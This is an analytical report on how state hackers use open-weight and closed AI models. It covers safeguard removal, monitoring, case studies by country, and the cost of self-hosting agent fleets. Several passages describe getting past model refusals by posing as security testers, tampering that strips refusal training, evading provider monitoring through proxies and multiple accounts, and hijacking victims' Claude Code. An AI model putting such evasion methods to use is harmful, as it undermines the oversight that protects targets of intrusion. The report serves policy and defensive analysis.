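### What Moonshot's test can show

Moonshot tested two versions of nearly the same model, which gives better evidence about filtering than comparing different companies' models would. Keeping the test private also helps, because other developers can't train their models on the answers. CAISI keeps some of its tests private too.

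The difficulty is that Moonshot wrote the test, ran it and published the results. Andreas Maier, who writes an AI newsletter, points out that the source is a launch post, not a technical report, but he calls its section on hacking frank (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot did admit that its filtered model was far better at exploits than the model it replaced, which a company trying to look safe might have left out.

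Developers' own tests can still mislead. DeepSeek's benchmarks put V4-Pro about two months behind leading American models in general ability, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't choose them to suit the result.

The test may also have had only 21 tasks, since all four of Moonshot's percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If so, and if each model tried each task once, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed two fewer tasks after the removal, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. A larger test or repeated attempts would make the result more reliable.

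Outsiders can now test the released model, but they can't repeat the comparison with the unfiltered build unless Moonshot gives them that build. AISI's tests on its cyber ranges confirm that the released model is still good at hacking. They don't show how well the removal worked on exploits, because AISI didn't test exploit building separately.

Even if the removal worked as Moonshot says, a hacker can choose another model. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, did better than the filtered Kimi on Moonshot's test, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. One developer's restraint affects hackers only if its model would otherwise have been the best available to them. The unfiltered Kimi might have been the best, at least on this test, so Moonshot may have delayed hackers' access to a more capable model.

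Moonshot also had the unfiltered build long enough to test it, and may still have it. If Chinese intelligence services can get private models from Chinese companies, the removal restrains them less than it restrains Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Moonshot may have had legal reasons for caution. AsiaOne reports that a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The rules were still a draft, and Moonshot must have begun training before they were proposed, but a developer that expected such rules would have reason to remove hacking data.

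### Attempts to make safeguards permanent

Researchers have worked for several years on safeguards that resist tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for protecting both refusals and restrictions on knowledge that could help people build weapons. The paper reported that this was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks it was tested against, and concluded that progress was possible. The result was encouraging, but a defence that survives every attack in one study can still fail against a later one.

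Defences against tampering are hard to compare because researchers test them against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common set of tests. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and finds that tampering can get existing models to comply with harmful requests without reducing their ability.

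That finding supports the claim that a state can remove refusal training without ruining the model. It is less direct evidence about long hacking operations, in which a small loss of reliability at each step could add up. A model that completes each step of a 20-step attack 99 percent of the time would finish the whole attack 82 percent of the time. If tampering lowered the rate for each step to 97 percent, the model would finish only 54 percent of the time. A short test might not reveal such a small drop per step, but a group could test several modified copies before an operation and keep the best.

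In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that critics have found tamper-resistant methods either too easy to get around or too damaging to a model's useful abilities. They think it is far too early to abandon this work and want developers to invest more in it. Better methods could help even if a determined state eventually defeated them, since criminals and small contractors might give up sooner. But it would still be risky for a developer to publish the weights before learning how much money and skill it would take to defeat the defence.

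### Closed models leak too

Not every closed model refuses as consistently as Claude did in SaferAI's test. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If SaferAI had compared GLM-5.2 with one of those models, it might have found a smaller difference.

Real hackers have gotten past Claude's refusal training, including the Chinese group of 2025 and the hacker in Addis Ababa. Newer versions may be harder to get around, but strict refusals can also block legitimate work. Refusals that prevent SaferAI from finishing a test could also prevent a company from investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face found.

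When someone discovers a jailbreak for a closed model, the provider can update its classifiers or replace the model, and every customer gets the change. Moonshot or Z.ai could publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but hackers could keep using the old one, and probably would if it were better at hacking.

### What monitoring adds after a refusal fails

A refusal blocks only one request, and the hacker can try again. Monitoring lets a provider connect requests made at different times, so a hacker who gets past the refusals still has to avoid suspicion for the whole operation.

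If each session has a probability *p* of raising an alert, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one alert in *n* sessions is:

P(at least one alert) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Even a poor detector can catch a heavy user. One that flags 1 percent of malicious sessions has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one alert within 100 such sessions and a 99 percent chance within 500, whereas refusing 1 percent of requests would barely slow the same hacker.

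The hacker in Addis Ababa set off alerts at roughly that rate. A provider that had reviewed his account after the first flag might have stopped him much earlier, but it would also have had to review many innocent customers, because legitimate security testers set off alerts too. Real sessions also aren't independent, since a hacker who learns what triggers an alert can avoid it. One who spreads the work over many accounts makes the pattern harder to see.

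Unlike a refusal, a ban forces the hacker to get another account, perhaps with another identity, and move the operation to it. The provider can keep the old records and look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

Publishing the weights removes the provider's ability to monitor requests from anyone who hosts the model privately. A hacking group can retry refused requests as often as it likes without an outsider noticing. Better refusal training doesn't replace that monitoring, because no provider has a record of the harmful requests the model still answers.

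Companies that host open-weight models for others could keep some of this protection. For example, a host could run Shieldstral alongside a larger model. Shieldstral is a small open-weight classifier from the French AI company Mistral that checks text and images against written rules. But hosting doesn't guarantee filtering. AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service for its tests, according to Faisal, and still met no refusals.

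### Judging a model without its safeguards

Because safeguards may not survive publication, a developer can test how dangerous a model is without them before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss. It delayed the release, retrained the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the retrained version wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available.

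The precaution was reasonable, since Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release. They object that OpenAI measured the danger against a changing standard, by its own rules and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier has the same weakness. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what hackers already have, even as the best available model keeps improving. A fixed limit, such as a rule against releasing any model that can break into a network with specified defences, would avoid this. It would also require a developer to withhold some models even after a competitor had published an equally dangerous one.

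## Which models state hackers have been seen using

Investigators have found state groups using open-weight models for some jobs and closed models for others. In most of the open-weight cases, it's unclear whether the group hosted the model itself. The clearest evidence of self-hosting comes from a North Korean group that had set up software for hosting a model but still seemed to be learning what to do with it.

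### China

In August, TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development (Bloomberg, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). The company couldn't always identify the model, but said Chinese hackers liked DeepSeek's models because they performed well, cost little to run and were easy to customise. Charles Li, its chief analyst, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said hackers also wanted Western models, but had to work much harder to get past their safeguards.

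NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated copy of the story, gives five examples:

| Hackers | Model | Use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Writing exploit code | TeamT5 |
| Huapi | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system | TeamT5 |
| Teleboyi | Apparently DeepSeek | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains | TeamT5 |
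| Slime22 | Claude, through Claude Code | Moving between machines at a Taiwanese technology company | TeamT5 |
| A seller of hacking software | ChatGPT | Helping to decrypt stolen Signal messages | CyCraft, a security firm |

TeamT5 says it obtained scripts and logs that show government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A script that calls a model normally contains the server's address, so TeamT5 may know where the models ran, but the story doesn't include that detail. If the hackers used DeepSeek's own service, they still had a provider and didn't need the published weights. But customising a model is much easier with the weights, so some groups probably run their own copies.

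The doubling is harder to interpret because the story gives no counts or dates, and TeamT5 could have seen more attacks for other reasons, such as new orders from Beijing or better detection. If AI did cause much of the increase, the groups did so with models well behind the best, which would support Uren's view that a lot of hacking needs only moderate ability.

TeamT5 had not recorded any attack involving Kimi K3, and thinks this is because the model costs hackers too much to run. But Moonshot had announced the model only in July, and investigators often discover attacks months later. Cost would also deter hackers from self-hosting the model more than from using a hosted version, since hosted use costs little even for Kimi K3's successor.

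Some Chinese hackers still made the effort to use American models. Slime22 had already broken into the Taiwanese company when it asked Claude to help it reach other machines with a standard set of security-testing tools. The hackers posed as an engineer running tests, much as the Chinese group had in 2025.

The ChatGPT case became known because the hackers had left a shared drive open to the public. It held thousands of screenshots, some as recent as February, showing the work of a start-up with about ten employees. The company charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its hacking software. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers copied an employee's Signal database and asked ChatGPT to help build a tool to decrypt it.

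At least four hacking groups bought the start-up's software. One group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. State hackers can therefore benefit from a closed model without an account if a contractor uses the model to build their tools.

Regional blocks are unlikely to keep state hackers out. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese AI companies use a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", to reach American models. The companies also use resellers that automatically hide information about the user. The agencies were warning about companies that copy models, but hackers could buy access in the same way. A provider that detected the hacking might then be unable to tell who was responsible.

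### Russia

The best-known Russian case involves an open-weight model on someone else's server. In 2025, the group APT28 used malware called LameHug, which queried the model while running on the victim's computer. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, reported in November 2025 that this was the first time it had identified malware that queried a language model while running.

The LameHug malware sent requests through Hugging Face to an open-weight model, which wrote Windows commands for collecting files and system information (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Malware usually carries its commands with it, but LameHug's could differ from one victim to the next, which might help it get past software that looks for known patterns.

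The model, which appears in The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 64 gigabytes, far too much to copy onto a victim's computer unnoticed. APT28 could have run the model on its own server, but then the malware would have contacted a server that investigators could trace to the group. Traffic to Hugging Face is less suspicious because many developers use the site.

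APT28's LameHug malware relied on a model hosted by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could disable the part of the malware that needed the model by closing the account, at least until APT28 found another host. LameHug shows that open weights can give hackers a choice of providers, but it doesn't show that Russian hackers had learned to run models themselves.

A different Russian group, whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, used Claude for more demanding work on malware and stolen drone software. Google also linked malware containing AI-written decoy code to suspected Russian groups, but it is rarely possible to tell from such code which model wrote it.

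Two groups with different jobs are too few to show a trend, but the order of these cases is the opposite of what one might expect if open-weight models were steadily replacing closed ones.

### Iran

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, published in July, reviews Iran's use of AI in the first half of the year. When investigators could name the tool that Iranian hackers had used, it was nearly always Gemini or ChatGPT:

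- APT42, which researchers link to the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence organisation, used Gemini to write and debug malicious tools. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the person to respond.
- Ababil of Minab, a supposed activist group with probable ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases. It used the script in April against Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.
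- CyberAv3ngers, a persona that posed as a group of activists, used ChatGPT in 2024 to research the controllers that run industrial equipment.
- Storm-0817 used ChatGPT to translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian, also in 2024.

In all of these cases, the hackers used hosted, closed models. Google and OpenAI found most of the cases through their own services, which partly explains why Gemini and ChatGPT make up most of the list.

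In other cases, researchers inferred the use of AI from the malware itself. The security firm Group-IB examined a back door from the Iranian group MuddyWater and found emojis in four places in the code, where a human programmer would rarely put them. Google had already caught MuddyWater experimenting with Gemini, so Gemini is a reasonable guess, but the emojis could equally have come from a copy of Qwen on the group's own server.

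Recorded Future concluded that AI had made Iranian hackers faster without changing their basic methods, which were deceptive emails, stolen passwords and malware that erases data. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* calls AI an "efficiency multiplier" and judges that it probably helped write at least one recent data-wiping script. This help had limits in one campaign against Iranian activists. The security firm HarfangLab thought the campaign's developer had built it quickly with AI, but that the developer hadn't integrated the parts well and lacked a deep technical understanding.

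This evidence neither confirms nor refutes Leeron Walter's prediction that Iran would turn to local open-weight models, because the review relied on public reports, which are least likely to reveal a model on a private server. Iran's internet blackouts, one of which lasted 88 days according to SentinelOne, made the gaps in the evidence worse.

Iran may not need to build much software to switch to Chinese models. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that Iranian hackers might start running these models in harnesses such as Claude Code, as Chinese hackers already had. This would make investigations harder, because finding Claude Code on a hacker's machine wouldn't prove that the hacker had used Claude. In the Slime22 case, the hackers had to get past Claude's guardrails, which suggests they were using Claude itself.

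### North Korea

On 10 August, Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up tools for running AI models locally. The findings came from Genians, a South Korean security company that had spent months examining logs from one of the group's servers. Kimsuky used the server to control its malware, develop software, manage stolen data and study AI.

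Genians found three programs for running language models: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had created the key files it generates when first started, so the hackers had run it as well as downloaded it. GPT4All had created a database for searching a user's own documents and giving the relevant passages to a model. Genians took this as direct evidence that Kimsuky had tried to connect its files to an AI system. The group had also collected software for building agents, running models on graphics chips and transcribing speech recordings.

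An intelligence service could use this software to search thousands of stolen documents or transcribe hours of stolen calls. The work doesn't require a model good at hacking, and a closed model might not refuse it, since many companies analyse documents the same way. Kimsuky's main reason to do it locally would be to avoid giving the stolen material to an American company. Genians also thinks secrecy makes local models particularly attractive to a state group.

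Genians placed Kimsuky in a "research and knowledge acquisition" stage, partly because the hackers had saved many Korean-language tutorials. It found no sign that they had trained or fine-tuned a model, so they apparently hadn't removed a model's refusal training themselves, though they could have downloaded a model with it already removed. Genians doesn't name the models that Kimsuky ran. The programs Genians found can run small models on an ordinary computer, so the logs aren't evidence that Kimsuky could host one as large as GLM-5.2.

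The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* is only partly right to present the local models as a deliberate way to stay out of providers' sight, because Kimsuky also used commercial services. In the same logs, someone typed a question in Korean about disabling a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English and pasted it into ChatGPT. Kimsuky also used Cursor, an AI programming tool. The Next Web rightly cautions that the findings rest on one company's research and that nobody could independently verify them.

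The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong. The hackers repeatedly used North Korean spellings, even after correcting other mistakes, and one computer's manufacturer was listed as "Arirang", the name of a North Korean brand of tablets and phones. Before this, in 2025, Kimsuky used a closed model, ChatGPT, to make a fake South Korean military identity card for a deceptive email, according to Claims Journal (2025).

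Other North Korean groups use AI to get jobs and money. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described how groups it calls Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet used AI to invent identities for remote IT workers and keep up the deception after companies hired them. North Korean groups also used AI to understand networks they had broken into, find valuable records and avoid detection, according to CyberScoop. Microsoft had seen hackers experimenting with agents but not using them on a large scale. By October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though some had adopted it much more than others.

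In November, Google described MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group that exploited its victims' AI tools. The group attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, 2026). It used AI to deceive its way in, then changed the settings of the victims' copies of Claude Code so that the program downloaded a back door (Bureau of AI, *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, 2026).

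The victims had chosen Claude, so its use doesn't show that the group preferred it. Anthropic's identity checks and bans would have been little use because the accounts belonged to legitimate customers. A group that spreads malware this way avoids some provider safeguards without needing its own model.

### A lone hacker with DeepSeek

A case without a known state link shows more clearly why a hacker might choose an open-weight model. In July, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who was attacking organisations in Asia. He ran DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent and gave it instructions through Telegram.

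According to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, a Chinese hacker chose DeepSeek because Western models had refused the work. The DeepSeek agent could scan for targets and try to exploit them by itself, but its attacks failed on systems that required a login. The hacker then used conventional methods to steal data and run commands on victims' machines. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so its details are less reliable than those of a full investigation.

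The safeguards on Western models led this hacker to use a substitute, which failed. But the safeguards didn't protect the victims, because he could break in without AI. It's unclear whether a better model would have succeeded, since a login requirement can stop a skilled person too. An experienced state group could have combined the agent's scanning with passwords the group had already stolen.

### What investigators can see

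Each kind of evidence reveals some uses of AI and misses others:

| Evidence | Example | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's records | Anthropic's report on the Russian espionage group | The model, the requests and often the targets | Other providers' models and self-hosting |
| Malware that calls a model | LameHug | The model and where it runs | AI that hackers use before an attack |
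| Hackers' servers and files | Kimsuky's logs, the Chinese start-up's screenshots | Both hosted and self-hosted use | Groups that keep their files hidden |
| Traces in the malware | MuddyWater's emojis | That a model probably helped | Which model it was and where it ran |

Google can see more of how hackers use AI than most AI companies can because it also investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant, its incident response business, as well as on Gemini and its own research. On a victim's network, Mandiant might find a script that calls a self-hosted model. But if the hackers run the whole harness on their own machines, the victim sees only the resulting attack, which could look much like one by a skilled person or a different model.

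Recorded Future argues that AI agents can also make attackers harder to identify by obscuring the habits investigators use to recognise a group, such as its coding style and working hours. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

Even a provider's own records can show the wrong user for a model. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used a stolen credential to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics chips to keep running models. Google, which reported the case, didn't link it to a state. A state group that did this would get a powerful server without buying one, and the provider would bill the victim and record the activity under the victim's name.

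Because providers can search their own logs, public reports probably overstate the share of hacking that involves closed models. Let *s* be the share of AI-assisted operations that use self-hosted models, and assume the rest use closed ones. If investigators discover and report a fraction *d* of each kind, then:

self-hosted share of reports = s × d(self-hosted) ÷ [s × d(self-hosted) + (1 − s) × d(closed)]

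Suppose investigators report 20 percent of operations that use closed models but only 2 percent of those that use self-hosted ones. If the two kinds of operation are equally common, self-hosted models will appear in only 9 percent of reports. Even if four-fifths of operations use them, they will appear in only 29 percent. These rates are invented, but anyone estimating *s* from public reports has to assume some.

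By the same reasoning, a lack of reports proves little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iranian groups host their own models, and a 10 percent chance that a public report would reveal it within a year if they did. After a year without such a report, the estimate should fall only to 47 percent. If the chance of a report had been 60 percent, the estimate should fall to 29 percent. The 10 percent figure seems closer to the truth for self-hosting, since Genians found Kimsuky's software only through access to the server's logs.

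The known cases are a minimum, and nobody can use them to calculate how many others there are. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report finds that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is hard to track, even though the users are mostly businesses with no reason to hide it. State hackers' use must be even harder to track. But SentinelOne warns, in a discussion of unreported attacks inside Iran, that missing evidence doesn't justify treating rumours as facts.

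In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own AI model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Some hackers who appear to use private models may therefore be using closed models hosted by a provider.

### Why hackers still use closed models

State hackers still use closed models even though Anthropic and OpenAI can see their work, which suggests that open-weight models aren't yet full substitutes. Biased reporting can make closed models look more popular than they are, but it doesn't explain why the groups that providers caught chose to use them.

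How strongly a case suggests that hackers think Western models are better depends on the task. Kimsuky didn't need an advanced model to answer a question about antivirus settings, and Storm-0817 could have translated LinkedIn profiles with almost any model. They probably used ChatGPT because it was convenient and they weren't very worried about being caught. Slime22 is stronger evidence, because Chinese hackers could easily get DeepSeek, but this group took the trouble to deceive Claude when it wanted help inside a company's network. Li's comment that Western models are in demand despite their stricter safeguards also suggests that hackers think they are better.

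Most of the dated cases of closed-model misuse predate GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and the stronger open-weight models that followed in August and November. These cases show that some hackers preferred closed models when the alternatives were worse, but they are weak evidence of what the same hackers would choose now. Hackers' use of AI is also changing quickly. In March, Microsoft had not yet seen them use agents on a large scale. By November, they were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems, according to the latest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

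Hackers may also stay with closed models because getting caught does them little harm. If a group can buy another account through a proxy, a ban only interrupts its work. Continued misuse would then show that monitoring doesn't deter the group much, and the group might not bother to switch even if an open-weight model were nearly as good. Saxe's argument that the risk of exposure had been holding hackers back would be wrong for at least some groups.

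Groups can also divide their work between models. Kimsuky asked ChatGPT technical questions while preparing local software to search the group's own files. A Chinese group could use DeepSeek for scanning and Claude only for tasks DeepSeek can't do. A provider that catches such a group would see only the requests sent to its own model, so it might miss most of the operation and overestimate how much the group depends on that model.

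## The hardware and cost of running many agents on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is free to download, but someone has to pay for the chips that run it. A hacking group that uses a hosted model pays only for the tokens its agents use, while a group that hosts the model itself pays for whole servers, even when no agents are working. The number of servers it needs depends first on how much memory the model's weights take up.

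### Memory for the weights

Each parameter is a number, and storing it more precisely takes more bits:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, so the weights need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128, which isn't enough to hold the weights.

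The actual download is larger, at 1,561 gigabytes, according to the chip-rental company Spheron. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Spheron calculates that the model is 25 gigabytes too large for eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Eight B300s, which have more memory, hold it with 743 gigabytes to spare.

Running Kimi K3 on H200 chips requires at least two eight-chip servers joined by a fast network, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with the free software vLLM. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes a larger setup with 32 H200s.

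The same formula gives very different results for other models:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits | What could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | Eight B300s or sixteen H200s, at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 1,600 GB | Eight H200s, at 4 bits |
| GLM-5.2 | 743 billion | 39 billion | 372 GB | 743 GB | Eight H200s, at 8 bits |
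| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 284 GB | Two H200s, at 4 bits |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | Up to 27 billion | 14 GB | 27 GB | One good gaming graphics card, at 4 bits |

The DeepSeek figures come from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* and the GLM figures from vLLM's *GLM-5.2*. A server needs more memory than the weights take up, and vLLM's minimum for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits is 893 gigabytes, 20 percent more than the weights. Saxe was therefore right that eight H200s could run GLM-5.2.

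Newer versions of these models don't need more memory. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory but makes each number less precise, which can make the model worse. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so the standard version already accounts for the lost precision. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model at 2.5 bits per parameter, which lets it fit on one server with eight H200s. A group that used it would need half as many servers, but would have to test whether the model could still complete a long attack.

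### Why a huge model needs less computing than its size suggests

All the large models in the table are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights are divided into blocks, called experts, and each model uses only a few of these for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 16 of them per token, plus two that it always uses. In total, it uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or under 4 percent.

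The next token may use different experts, so all of them must stay in fast memory. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, while computation per token depends on the number in use. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Kimi K3 needs about 100 times as much memory as a 27-billion-parameter model, but only about four times as much computation per token if the smaller model uses all its parameters.

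A mixture-of-experts model is therefore expensive to set up but fairly cheap to run under constant load. This suits a company with thousands of customers much better than a hacking group that runs a few agents each week.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the harness has to send the history again at every step, including the instructions, past commands and their results. If an agent starts with *a* tokens and adds *b* tokens at each of *n* steps, the total it reads is:

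tokens read = n × a + b × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads about 7 million tokens in 100 steps, although its history never exceeds 120,000. In 200 steps, it reads 24 million.

For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recorded staff using coding agents in real work and published 393 of the sessions. The median request sent the model 142,000 tokens and got 444 back. In 44 percent of sessions, the main agent started other agents, typically four.

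At those rates, a run of 100 million tokens would cover about 700 requests, and the model would write only about 310,000 of those tokens. Hacking agents may use tokens differently, since a network scan can produce pages of output, but they also reread a growing history.

Rereading text takes little computation because the server can store its calculations from the first reading in a cache. In the coding sessions, the calculations for more than 95 percent of the text sent to the model could come from the cache. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, loading the saved calculations for 32,000 tokens from a server's ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, while processing the tokens again took about 2.5 seconds.

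Providers pass on some of this saving. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input to Kimi K3, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. If 95 percent of the input is cached, a 100-million-token run with the proportions above costs about $48. Without a cache, it would cost about $304.

The saving shrinks when an agent waits, because servers delete caches to make room for other work. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default. Only about a tenth of the pauses in the coding sessions lasted more than a minute, but a hacking agent might wait much longer for a slow scan, especially if its operators are trying to avoid detection.

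### How many agents fit on a server

The cache takes up memory too:

memory needed = weights + agents × tokens per agent × cache per token

All the agents on a server share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache for any history it doesn't share with the others. The number of agents a server can support therefore depends on how much memory is left after loading the weights.

Quilici and colleagues tested how many agent sessions a server could run at once with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A server with eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and ran 384 sessions, with about 112,000 tokens for each. A server with eight B200s had room for 22 million tokens and ran 196 sessions. The B300 server has only 50 percent more memory, but the model's weights take up the same amount on both servers, so the B300 server has about twice as much left for agents.

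Developers have also made the cache smaller. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of that of the earlier V3.2, according to SemiAnalysis. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The dimensions in SemiAnalysis' profile imply about 14 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, so an agent with 142,000 tokens of history would need about 2 gigabytes, plus a fixed few hundred megabytes.

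Thirty such agents would need roughly 70 gigabytes of memory if the server stored each cache once. Some setups keep a full copy of each cache on every chip, which gives faster answers but would raise the total to nearly 600 gigabytes on eight chips. Even that should fit on a B300 server alongside Kimi K3, though with little memory to spare.

For GLM-5.2 on eight B200s, vLLM suggests starting with a limit of 32 simultaneous requests when histories may reach a million tokens. H200s have less memory, so Saxe's eight could probably support a few dozen agents with long histories, but not hundreds.

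### Why one agent costs almost as much as ten

To generate a token, the chips have to read the weights needed for that token from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When several agents need a token at the same time, batching lets the chips read the shared weights once for all of them.

Mixtures of experts gain less from small batches because different agents need different experts. If each of *n* agents picks 16 of Kimi K3's 896 experts at random, the share of experts that the chips have to read is:

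share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 16/896)^n

One agent uses 1.8 percent of the experts, or 16. Ten agents together use about 17 percent, or nearly 15 experts per agent, so batching them saves little of this work. With 96 agents, the share is 82 percent, or fewer than eight experts per agent. Agents doing similar tasks may choose the same experts more often than this calculation assumes.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* and companion comparisons by SemiAnalysis and SemiAnalysis estimate what a large cloud company that owns its chips would spend per million tokens of agent work:

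| Chip | Agents at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1 | $4.85 |
| H200 | 7 | $2.86 |
| H200 | 14 | $1.88 |
| B300 | 2 | $0.30 |
| B300 | 10 | $0.11 |
| B200 | 96 | $0.05 |

On each type of chip, running more agents lowers the cost per token but slows each agent. By this measure, batching seems to save more than the expert calculation suggests, partly because a single agent leaves the chips idle while it waits for its tools.

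The difference between chip generations is even larger. An H200 costs about half as much per hour as a B300, but the lowest H200 cost per token in the table is more than 17 times the lowest B300 cost. Quilici and colleagues partly blame the software, which vLLM's developers and Nvidia haven't optimised for this model on older chips. Better software could therefore narrow the gap without new hardware.

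### What hosted use costs

AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range from the developers' advertised prices. The last column extends those prices to 30 runs:

| Model | One run | Per million tokens | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | $0.85 | $2,550 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $0.46 | $1,380 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.01 | $36 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its bills may have differed. Some runs also fail. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

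At these prices, a group could try the same attack with V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds and the target doesn't notice the failures.

### Thirty runs on Kimi K3

Suppose a group wants to run 30 agents at once on Kimi K3, each using 100 million tokens, for a total of 3 billion. The group could pay a hosting company by the token, rent servers or buy them.

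For rented and owned servers, the cost depends on how quickly the chips get through the work:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives a measured speed of 6,083 tokens per second per B300 when each agent receives 50 new tokens per second. That speed includes text the model rereads from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour. Dividing the hourly cost by the number of tokens processed in an hour gives about $0.10 per million tokens, which agrees with Morph's figure.

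The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Each server has eight B300s and supports about ten agents at this speed, so the group needs three servers. They would process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours.
- The hosted price is Moonshot's, with between 90 and 99 percent of input coming from the cache.
- Renting a B300 costs $7.20 to $12 an hour. This range comes from *Unit economics for an "unlimited" enterprise / sovereign plan*, an anonymous business estimate that assumes prices instead of surveying them, so it is the weakest input.
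- Owning costs between $2.26 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a large cloud company, and twice that. The higher figure is a guess at what a small buyer might pay without bulk discounts or an existing data centre.

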